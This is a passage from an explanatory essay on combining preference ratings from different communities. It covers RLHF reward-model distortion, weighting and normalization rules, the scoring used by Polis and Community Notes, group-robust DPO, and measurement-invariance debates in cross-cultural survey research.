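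0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

or about 54% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices gives a a lead of about 0.14, although b has the higher average utility. More users would only make this wrong answer more precise.

This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Doubling a preference from 2 units to 4 raises the chance of choosing the preferred answer only from 88% to 98%. Near zero, the curve is almost straight, so if both groups' preferences were a tenth as strong, a would win about 49% of comparisons and the pooled result would correctly favor b. As people's opinions get firmer, pooling loses more of the information about how strongly they feel, and eventually most of it.

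Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could have had twice the average utility.

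When each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If nothing limits how far training can change the language model, standard reward modeling has a distortion of at most D². For large β, the distortion can reach at least about β, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum.

| β | Chance of choosing the better answer when the utility gap is 1 | Unavoidable distortion, D | Upper limit for standard reward modeling, D² |
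|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

A population with β = 5 shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. Yet the special answer wins only about half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% slightly prefer the alternative. The other answers also split evenly among themselves, so no method can tell from the comparisons which answer is 2.5 times better.

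The worst case is much worse when developers limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, as they usually do. Distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, one answer appears in nearly all the comparisons, so the reward model fits those well but ranks two rarer answers in the wrong order. If the starting model almost never produces the common answer, the trained model is effectively limited to the two rare ones and ends up favoring the worse.

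Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It chooses a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds D. But no method with one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below D, so even the best method cannot recover all the lost information about preference intensity.

These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose far less. The theory also assumes that β is the same for everyone and that utilities are comparable between people. In real data, a group that chooses very consistently may care more or may only answer more carefully, and stretch is ambiguous in the same way.

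### Asking the same person again

Repeating a comparison shows how often a person chooses the same answer, which gives some information about the strength of their preference that a single choice doesn't. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeats are needed to rank AI models by average utility when users disagree. Each user compares the same two models on the same task d times. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, the required d grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate. Many users are also needed.

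The obvious method needs many more repeats. It estimates each user's utility gap from their choices, keeps the estimate within the possible range, and averages over users. A user whose true gap is at the top of the range can get an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high, so the average is biased. Adding users doesn't remove this bias, and adding repeats reduces it slowly. In the worst case, d must grow in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of repeats. Under the logarithmic rule, halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats.

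One of the better methods gives a user with W choices for a and L choices for b the score

(H(W) − H(L)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

Applied to the earlier population of 60% and 40%, with β = 1, it gives these expected results:

| Comparisons per user | Majority's estimated preference for a (true value 2) | Minority's estimated preference for b (true value 4) | Average over all users |
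|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 | a leads by 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.76 | a leads by 0.12 |
| 12 | 1.91 | 2.88 | b leads by 0.005 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 3.50 | b leads by 0.20 |

With up to 11 comparisons per user, the method still picks the wrong answer, because distinguishing someone who chooses b 98% of the time from someone who chooses it 90% of the time takes many repeats. Aiyer and Shao also describe a version that randomly varies the number of repeats. Some users make many comparisons, but in one set of simulations the average was never more than 2.24 per user.

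Existing data rarely contain such repeats. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes covered different questions. Forum totals contain none, because each member can vote only once on a comment.

Collecting repeats on purpose can violate the proof's assumption that each choice is independent of the last. Someone who remembers the question will probably give the same answer again, and twelve identical answers would then look like a very strong preference even if the person hardly cares. The method also requires a known β that is the same for everyone. If one community's members choose more consistently out of habit, the calculation will assign them stronger preferences and give their opinions more influence over the ranking.

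## How much weight each community receives

Suppose reference items have shown that communities A and B use the scale the same way, so their raw scores are comparable. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each community. A rates answer X 1 point above Y, and B rates Y 1.5 points above X. If the communities count equally, Y wins, as it did in the plain average. If they are weighted by number of readers (100,000 for A and 1,000 for B), X wins by 8.47 to 7.49. X wins whenever A has more than 60% of the weight, but the scores don't determine what A's weight should be.

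Every system trained on feedback from several communities weights them somehow, though developers rarely say how. A developer who pools all comparisons weights each community by the number of pairs it supplies. The training loss also matters. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats RLHF as an election in which the loss determines the voting rule. The Bradley-Terry loss corresponds to the Borda count, in which each voter gives an answer one point for every alternative they rank below it.

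### Five weighting rules

The table applies five possible rules to the raw scores. The precision row assumes that A supplied ten times as many ratings as B and that all ratings are equally noisy. The row for affected people assumes that 70% of the AI system's future users resemble B's members.

| Rule | A's share of the weight | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 99% | 8.47 | 7.49 | X |
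| One community, one vote | 50% | 6.75 | 7.00 | Y |
| Weight by precision | 91% | 8.18 | 7.41 | X |
| Weight by people affected | 30% | 6.05 | 6.80 | Y |
| Lowest community score | not fixed | 5.0 | 6.5 | Y |

The best argument for counting people equally is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently between gambles, that society treats everyone symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. This requires more than a head count, because a strong preference adds more to the sum than a mild one.

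The main objection to weighting communities by audience size is that a small community can lose every time. If A has 100 readers for each reader of B, and A's members prefer X by an average of one point, B's members would have to prefer Y by more than 100 points to change the result, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. Vote totals also don't measure a community's size, because a forum's most active members cast most of the votes.

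Giving each community equal weight protects small communities with distinct norms or knowledge. It also makes sense if members of a forum copy each other's votes. But each reader of B then has 100 times the influence of a reader of A, and the result depends on how readers are divided into communities. If A splits into two forums with the same opinions as before, the winner changes to X, which averages 7.33 across the three communities against 7.17 for Y.

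Splitting A does not change its total weight under a head count or inverse-variance weighting, because each half has half of A's members. Under random-effects weighting, splitting can increase the total. In the earlier example with τ² = 1, a forum with a sampling variance of 0.01 had a weight of 0.99. Splitting it produces two forums with a weight of 0.98 each, which nearly doubles its influence. A developer who uses random-effects weights and treats every subreddit as a community but Stack Exchange as a single one therefore gives Reddit much more influence, perhaps without noticing.

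Weighting by precision gives the most accurate average if every community is judging the same fact, such as whether a piece of code runs. When communities want different things, precision is a poor measure of how much each should count. It gives more weight to communities that supply a lot of data and less to those whose members disagree with each other, because disagreement makes their average less certain.

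Weighting by the people affected gives more weight to those who will live with the result. If a chatbot will answer questions from people with diabetes, their opinion of its answers seems to matter more than that of the crowdworkers who rated them. But somebody has to decide who is affected and by how much, and the raters may include few of those people. Suppose a group makes up 30% of users but only 30 of 1,000 raters. Giving the group 30% of the weight makes each of its raters count ten times as much as they would if all raters counted equally. If opinions vary as much within the group as among the other raters, the weighted average is about as uncertain as one from 285 equally weighted raters.

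The last rule judges each answer by the community that likes it least, so a good average can't hide a system's failure to serve one community. Its best-known drawback is that a tiny gain for the worst-off group outweighs any loss to everyone else. It is also unusually sensitive to rating habits, because a shift that would cancel in a comparison of averages can still change which community counts as worst off. B gives lower scores than A to both X and Y, so B alone decides. If B's members were 3 points harsher than A's, their corrected scores would be 8.0 for X and 9.5 for Y. The lowest scores would then be 8.0 for X and 7.5 for Y, and X would win instead of Y.

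A milder version guarantees every group a minimum, then maximizes the average. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies this for a developer who can make only a limited number of preference queries. For each group, the developer ranks the possible queries by how much utility the group would lose without them and selects from the top until the group reaches its minimum. The developer then uses the remaining queries to prevent the largest remaining losses in any group. The paper proves that if there are enough queries to meet all the minimums, some set of group weights leads to the same allocation. Finding those weights may require more than one adjustable setting.

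### Rescaling as a rule of fair influence

When options are compared by their average scores, doubling a community's weight has the same effect as doubling all its scores. Rescaling scores therefore redistributes influence among communities. Economists and philosophers have defended particular rescaling formulas for how they distribute influence, even when nobody can compare how strongly different people feel.

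Range normalization applies min-max scaling to each person's utilities, so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Gambles determine the values in between. If someone is indifferent between an option and a gamble with a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst, that option gets 0.7. Adding up these values over everyone is called relative utilitarianism.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive relative utilitarianism from a weakened form of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them requires society's choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly relax this condition so that strength of preference can count, and relative utilitarianism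 is the only method that satisfies the resulting conditions. Karni and Weymark derive it by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's assumptions, which applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

Normalization also limits what raters can gain by exaggerating. The essay *Comparing Utilities* argues that members of a group should not gain by claiming stronger preferences than they have. Under range normalization, multiplying all of one's ratings by ten changes nothing, but a rater can still exaggerate by moving middling ratings to the ends of the scale. Random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, removes the incentive to do this too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a method that nobody can manipulate.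 With A and B's readers, random dictatorship would pick someone from A 99% of the time.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, criticize range normalization because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. They write mainly about how someone unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory a fair influence, but they consider the arguments relevant to comparisons between people too. For example, community C might give five of ten answers a 1 and the other five a 0, while community D gives one answer a 1, one a 0 and the other eight 0.5. Both sets of scores already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization doesn't change them. Yet the average gap between two answers is 0.56 in C and only 0.20 in D, so C has almost three times as much influence on a typical choice. Equalizing the standard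 deviations stretches D's scores by a factor of 2.2 and raises its average gap to 0.45.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance with a geometric argument that it gives communities "equal say". A community that gives every answer the same score has no influence on which answer wins, so a community's influence can be measured by how far its scores lie from the nearest set of identical scores. For two answers with scores of 4 and 1, the nearest identical pair is 2.5 and 2.5, at a distance of √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1. For any fixed number of answers, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so communities have equal say when their scores have equal variance.

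The result depends on ordinary straight-line distance. If distance means the largest change to any single score, the same argument supports range normalization instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they call their conclusion tentative. The choice can change which option wins for A and B. Suppose A's scores run from 2 to 10 and B's from 0 to 10. After dividing by the range, A's preference for X is 0.125 and B's preference for Y is 0.15, so Y wins. After dividing by the standard deviation, X wins, as it did with z-scores.

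The strongest objection to equal variance is that it reduces the influence of people who have more at stake. Suppose equal numbers of kidney patients and curious readers rate medical answers, and a point of approval represents the same strength of feeling in both groups. The patients' approval has a standard deviation of 4, because a bad answer could harm them, and the readers' has a standard deviation of 1. The patients prefer one answer by 4 points, and the readers prefer another by 1.5. Normalization changes these preferences to 1 and 1.5, so the readers' preferred answer wins.

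Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which holds that the stakes are higher under some moral theories than others, and that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. Communities consist of people, which makes both the appeal to fairness and the complaint about stakes more persuasive.

Calculating each community's spread over everything it rates, instead of separately for each question, lets the patients have a large influence on questions about kidneys and a small one elsewhere, although their overall influence is still no greater than the readers'. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prove that normalizing each decision separately can produce circular choices. Suppose three communities rank three answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Normalizing each pair of answers separately gives every community an equal vote on that pair. Answer 1 then beats 2, 2 beats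 3, and 3 beats 1, each by two votes to one.

### Polis and group-informed consensus

Polis is an online tool for public consultations in which participants vote on each other's short statements. Its software sorts people into opinion groups by how they voted, and then scores each statement by multiplying one fraction per group:

group-informed consensus = product over groups of (agreeing + 1) / (voting + 2)

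The added numbers work like the imaginary votes in a Bayesian average, so a group that hasn't voted on a statement contributes one half. The table shows three statements on which everyone in a group of 900 and a group of 100 voted:

| Statement | Agree, group of 900 | Agree, group of 100 | Overall support | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 810 | 10 | 82% | 0.10 |
| Second | 630 | 70 | 70% | 0.49 |
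| Third | 810 | 50 | 86% | 0.45 |

The second statement has the least support overall but the highest consensus score. Its score is (631/902) × (71/102), while the first statement's is (811/902) × (11/102). *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the formula is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority", and that a single small group united in opposition can keep a statement's score low. A group's size barely matters, so five people who form their own group and all disagree multiply a statement's score by 1/7.

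According to the same page, scores can vary significantly with how Polis's clustering algorithm groups people. The grouping therefore largely determines how much each person counts. If the algorithm split the 900 into two groups of 450 with identical opinions, the second statement's score would fall to 0.34 and the third's to 0.40, so the third would now win.

### How Community Notes discounts one-sided support

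Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), does not need to divide people into groups. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, the platform displayed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced this rule:

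predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

The first three terms match the baseline that recommender systems use. μ takes the place of the global mean, the rater's leniency, i(rater), is the user bias, and the note's own helpfulness, i(note), is the item bias. The last term captures viewpoint by multiplying the rater's position on a line by the note's. It is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these positions from the ratings alone, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and puts people who rate notes alike close together.

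The platform scores each note only by i(note). Approval from a lenient rater adds little to this score because i(rater) already predicts it, and approval from raters who share the note's viewpoint adds little because the viewpoint term predicts it. In the original version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

The model penalizes large values of i five times as heavily as large values of f to keep partisan approval out of the score. Suppose ten people rate a note helpful, with μ and everyone's leniency at zero. If all ten have a position of +1, the best fit gives the note a score of 0.17 and a position of 0.83, so viewpoint accounts for five-sixths of the approval. If five have a position of +1 and five have −1, viewpoint cannot explain their agreement, and the score rises to 0.99.

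The model also contains a rule about weights. Take the first two Polis statements and place the group of 900 at +1 and the group of 100 at −1. With this many ratings, the penalties hardly matter, and the fit reproduces both groups' approval rates:

score + position = approval in the group of 900

score − position = approval in the group of 100

The score, including μ, is therefore the plain average of the two rates, 0.5 for the first statement and 0.7 for the second. Each camp gets half the weight regardless of its size. A minority spread across both camps gets no such protection. If 5% of the people in each camp belong to a linguistic minority and all of them reject a note, they can lower its score by at most 0.05. In Polis, the same 50 people could almost veto a statement if the software classified them as a group.

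The original design gave some raters no weight. After a provisional round of scoring, the system removed anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. This rule and a filter on people who wrote poorly rated notes together excluded about half of the raters.

### Results on X

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the model in surveys of the platform's users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes from the baseline methods, and Democrats about 3 points. The company used that survey to choose the algorithm, so the results may overstate how well the chosen algorithm performs. In a new survey in April 2022,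 which included notes with scores too low for display, the reduction in agreement was 26%.

Independent evidence on quality is weaker. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the months before and after the February 2022 change in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Ten evaluators scored 80 notes from each period and rated the later ones higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). Contributors' estimated positions became less polarized, even among those active in both periods, while the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Other changes on the platform could have contributed. If the new rule was responsible, people changed how they rated once they knew what the system rewarded, which means a weighting rule can alter the data it is applied to.

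The price of requiring agreement is that most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analyzed 1.9 million notes. Of those that called a post misleading, 12% reached the public and 85% never got a clear verdict. Notes about elections did worse than others written at the same time:

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
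|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. The rule blocks accurate election notes, along with some that may deserve to be blocked. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examines a rumor that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Pratt had received 21,870 votes, but a news agency's automated feed added them a minute after the other candidates' totals. Volunteers and AI tools wrote 60 notes on posts making the claim, and 51 corrected it. None appeared, though not for lack of ratings. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can act as a veto on a basic fact. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*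 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppresses many helpful notes and is highly sensitive to biased raters.

Another difficulty is that a single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the line captures the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding this second dimension reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also the least divisive on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that were the most divisive on it.

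These notes would still fail the present rule under a two-dimensional model, because their helpfulness scores stay low in both versions. But the model would show who supports them. The platform could then require agreement across both divides, which would block more notes, or across either one, which would allow more. Andreou and Sirivianos do not choose between these options.

Small language communities have a simpler problem, which is a shortage of ratings. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the typical Greek note received only 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raises the Greek figure to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities in the study, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment. This evidence supports recruiting more raters rather than lowering the threshold for small communities,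 which a coordinated group could also take over more easily. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has warned that community notes could in some contexts favor dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups.

### Training on the worst-served group

Researchers have built protection of the worst-off group directly into language model training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this for methods like DPO. A survey, *RLHF* (2025), gives the objective for a version called Group-Robust DPO:

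choose the model that minimizes [the maximum over group weights of the sum of (group's weight × group's average loss)] + a penalty for moving far from the starting model

During training, the algorithm raises the weights of groups whose choices the model predicts badly, so the model has to improve for them. The earlier example with 90 pairs from A and 10 from B shows the effect when two groups want opposite things:

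| | Pooled training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| X's lead in reward | 2.2 | 0 |
| Average loss, A's pairs | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Average loss, B's pairs | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Average loss, all pairs | 0.33 | 0.69 |

If we ignore the penalty for moving from the starting model, the weights settle at one half each, regardless of how many pairs each group supplied, and the model becomes indifferent between X and Y. Protecting B doubles the average loss in this example. The increase should be smaller in real data, where groups agree on many comparisons. According to the survey, Group-Robust DPO narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% compared with ordinary DPO, with the same average win rate. That figure is second-hand, and a narrower gap alone would not show how much the worst-served group gained.

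A high loss can also mean that a group's choices are hard to predict. Suppose the members of one community agree on 95% of comparisons and those of another on 60%. Even a model that predicts these percentages exactly has an average loss of 0.20 on the first community and 0.67 on the second. The objective then depends only on the second community, and the model could become much worse for the first without changing the maximum. It would help to measure each group's loss against the lowest loss that a model trained only on that group can reach, but small groups may not supply enough pairs to estimate that minimum.

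## When a difference in ratings is a difference in values

Normalization may remove some of a community's opinions from its scores before a developer weights them, and the weight then applies only to the opinions that remain. Whether any are removed depends on whether the community scores everything lower than others do, ranks items differently, or uses approval to mean something else.

Centering preserves differences in how communities rank items but removes differences in their overall rating level, whatever caused them. It cannot correct for votes that mean different things in different communities, because subtracting a constant does not turn a vote for "this belongs here" into a vote for "I agree".

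### A community that objects to medical advice from AI

Suppose two communities with identical rating habits score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10. Members of one are happy to get medical advice from a chatbot. Members of the other think a chatbot should never give any, so they score each medical answer four points lower, however good it is.

| | Others | Objectors | Others, centered | Objectors, centered |
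|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best medical answer | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle medical answer | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst medical answer | 6 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

After centering, the two communities' scores are indistinguishable. A reward model trained on them would learn which medical answers are better, but nothing about the objection.

Centering over a wider range of topics keeps only part of the objection and creates a false difference on other topics. Suppose both communities also score three cooking answers 8, 7 and 6. The objectors' overall mean is then 5 and the others' is 7. After centering, the best medical answer scores −1 among the objectors and 1 among the others, so the gap shrinks from four points to two. The best cooking answer scores 3 among the objectors and 1 among the others, as if the objectors liked it more, although both communities gave it an 8.

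The objection also disappears when raters compare pairs of medical answers, because both communities rank the three answers the same way. It shows up only if the developer includes an answer that the objectors would prefer, such as one that gives no medical advice and suggests seeing a doctor. If the objectors rate this referral 8 and the others rate it 5, it averages 6.5, while the best medical answer averages 6.

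Real datasets may often lack such an alternative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. Their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The researchers found that the usual ways of collecting preference data could not capture this variety, even on two of the most prominent dimensions of global value differences, because the candidate answers were too similar. They developed a different way of choosing candidates and used it to collect 233,319 comparisons. Their result suggests that some communities seem to agree only because the answers they were shown didn't differ on the values that divide them.

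### When raters answer different questions

The objectors may also have given low scores because of how they read the instructions. If the form asks "How good is this answer?", one person may judge its accuracy while another judges whether a chatbot should have answered at all. Asking about accuracy and appropriateness separately would reveal this difference, but adjusting the scores afterwards would not.

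Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish what a rating measures before deciding how to combine ratings. They think some responses express no real preference, so even a fair method of combining them would give weight to opinions nobody holds.

Recent datasets on cultural differences collect different kinds of judgment. *PLURAL* (2026), which adapts language models to national values, had 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compare two models' answers. They chose the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country, not the one they agreed with. *PLURAL* used this question because small panels rarely represent a whole country. But the question measures what people believe about their compatriots. A Brazilian who objects to medical chatbots, but thinks most Brazilians welcome them, should choose the answer that gives medical advice.

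In *CARE* (2025), native speakers rated how well answers to questions about their culture met that culture's expectations, and the researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs. Additional raters each scored answers to 75 randomly chosen questions and largely agreed with the original raters. This suggests they shared an idea of what suits the culture, but people can recognize a custom without approving of it. A developer who pooled these pairs with ordinary preferences would mix judgments of typicality, cultural fit and personal approval, even if every rater used the scale the same way.

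### Levels of equivalence

Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, distinguish three levels of comparability between two groups' scores. Under construct equivalence, the scores measure the same thing in both groups. Under measurement unit equivalence, they also share a unit but not a zero point, like temperatures in Kelvin and Celsius, where a rise of ten degrees means the same on both scales but a reading of 20 does not. Under scalar equivalence, the scores share both a unit and a zero point, so researchers can compare them directly.

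In the working equation, groups with the same stretch have measurement unit equivalence, and groups that also have the same shift have scalar equivalence. Centered scores therefore need only measurement unit equivalence if the developer uses them to compare differences within groups and not overall levels.

Researchers look for these levels by testing for measurement invariance, which means that questions relate to a trait in the same way in every group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the standard model:

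answer to a question = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept and loading work like a shift and a stretch, except that each question has its own. For chatbot ratings, the trait could be approval, measured by questions about accuracy, clarity, usefulness and tone. The test adds one restriction at a time:

| Level of invariance | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
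|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure: the same questions measure the same trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Structure and loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings and intercepts | Relationships and average levels of the trait |

At each step, researchers check how much worse the restricted model fits the data. They commonly accept the restriction if the comparative fit index, which equals 1 for a perfect fit, falls by no more than about 0.01. Survey data rarely meet the full requirements, so researchers often settle for partial or approximate invariance. Partial invariance requires at least two questions to have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Approximate invariance allows small differences in all questions, or larger ones in a minority of them.

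This test needs several questions about the same trait, but much AI feedback, such as an upvote, answers only one. Even three questions are too few to check the structure, because a model with one trait can then fit almost any pattern of answers. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, avoids this problem by testing three questions on trust in people together with three on trust in political institutions.

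Scalar invariance allows researchers to compare group averages, but individual scores require more. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that people from different groups with the same test score have the same expected level of the trait only if the groups also have equal averages and equally reliable scores. The same arithmetic applies to answers. Suppose approval averages 8 in one community and 5 in another, and 60% of the variance in each community's scores reflects real differences between answers. A score of 7 then suggests an approval of

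8 + 0.6 × (7 − 8) = 7.4 in the first community

5 + 0.6 × (7 − 5) = 6.2 in the second

This is partial pooling applied to answers, so the correction becomes small when each answer has many ratings.

### What the invariance test cannot detect

Groups can pass the test and still have different rating habits, because a shift that lowers every answer equally can look exactly like a lower average on the trait. The medical objectors would pass, and so would a community that simply rated everything four points lower. Van de Vijver and Tanzer warn that unfamiliar test material and the wish to make a good impression tend to affect every question on a form, which changes a group's average whether or not the trait differs.

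Bratt found a likely example in the European Social Survey, which normally uses interviewers. In its tenth round, during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people complete the questionnaire themselves. Reported trust was much lower in those countries than in the rounds before and after, while countries that kept interviewers had no such drop. Bratt's explanation is that people give more socially acceptable answers when an interviewer is present. The invariance test gave no warning:

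| Share of loadings and intercepts flagged as different between countries | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in people | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Trust in political institutions | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The test flagged fewer differences in the round with the known problem than in the rounds just before and after it. The change of method probably lowered the answers to all the trust questions together, and the model estimates lower trust when that happens.

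### The dispute over failed tests

Researchers disagree about what failing the test shows. Many think it suggests that groups understand the questions differently, so comparing their averages is unsafe. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that when groups have different averages, the arithmetic of a scale with fixed ends can cause a failure.

Suppose everyone in one community rates a chatbot 5 for usefulness, 7 for clarity and 9 for politeness. Everyone in a second community understands the questions the same way but thinks three points more highly of the chatbot on each. They would give 8, 10 and 12, but the scale stops at 10, so they give 8, 10 and 10. The gap is three points for usefulness and clarity but one point for politeness. The scale's upper limit alone causes the smaller gap, which makes the politeness question appear to work differently in the two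 communities.

Fixed ends also limit the correlations that the loadings depend on. The correlation between a group's answers to two statements can be as high as 1 if 50% agree with each, but no higher than 0.35 if 95% agree with one and 70% with the other.

Welzel and colleagues also question whether the answers have to correlate at all. The invariance test uses a reflective model, in which a hidden trait causes people's answers, so answers about the same trait should rise and fall together. In a formative model, the answers make up the index. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, which is the sum of what people drink, whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. If an index of values works this way, weak or uneven correlations between its parts are not a defect. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, had already proposed judging such an index mainly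 by how well it relates to other variables. Using an index of "emancipative values", they argue that questions can fail to converge among individuals and still reveal strong relationships between countries.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) make three objections, including that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for treating values as formative, and that some models are designed for scales with a few ordered categories. For example, suppose everyone who rejects the statement with 95% agreement also rejects the one with 70%. The ordinary correlation is 0.35, but a model that treats agreement as crossing a threshold on a hidden scale can recover the perfect relationship. Such models still need some variation in the answers, and they can't distinguish people who all choose the top category.

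The remaining objection is that relationships with other variables cannot establish comparability, because interpreting them already assumes it. Meuleman and colleagues give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) supports this objection with simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and survey data on attitudes to personal choice. A rating habit can be related to the outside variable. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a questionnaire's statements, appears to be higher in less democratic countries. If agreeing lowers a person's score for liberal values, acquiescence alone would make liberal values seem related to democracy.

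In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that different averages on a closed scale produce failures of invariance. They add that the emancipative values index explains and predicts other variables despite such failures. They particularly criticize the mainstream version of the test, so their argument leaves room for the models that Meuleman and colleagues recommend.

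Welzel and colleagues make a good case that a failed test does not prove that groups understand questions differently. But they have not shown that failures are generally harmless, since an index can predict well across many countries while misplacing a few. Meuleman and colleagues show that ignoring a failure can be harmful, but their examples can't establish what caused a failure elsewhere. A developer whose ratings fail the test should look at the questions involved, starting with those whose scores bunch at one end of the scale.

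The choice of method sometimes matters little. Using answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries, Bratt compared simple national averages with scores adjusted for approximate invariance. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.983 or more within each round. This supports using simple averages to describe countries, but a shift that affected every question equally would remain in both sets, so their agreement does not rule one out. The simple averages also had narrower confidence intervals than the adjusted scores and so understated the uncertainty.

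### How a correction distorted an index of cultural tightness

Removing a supposed habit can also create differences. The psychologist Gelfand calls societies "tight" if they have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if the reverse. The national tightness index that Gelfand and others published in 2011 used answers standardized within each person to remove acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* reexamines these data and argues that this procedure can exaggerate and misrepresent the real range of a trait and create false relationships with other variables.

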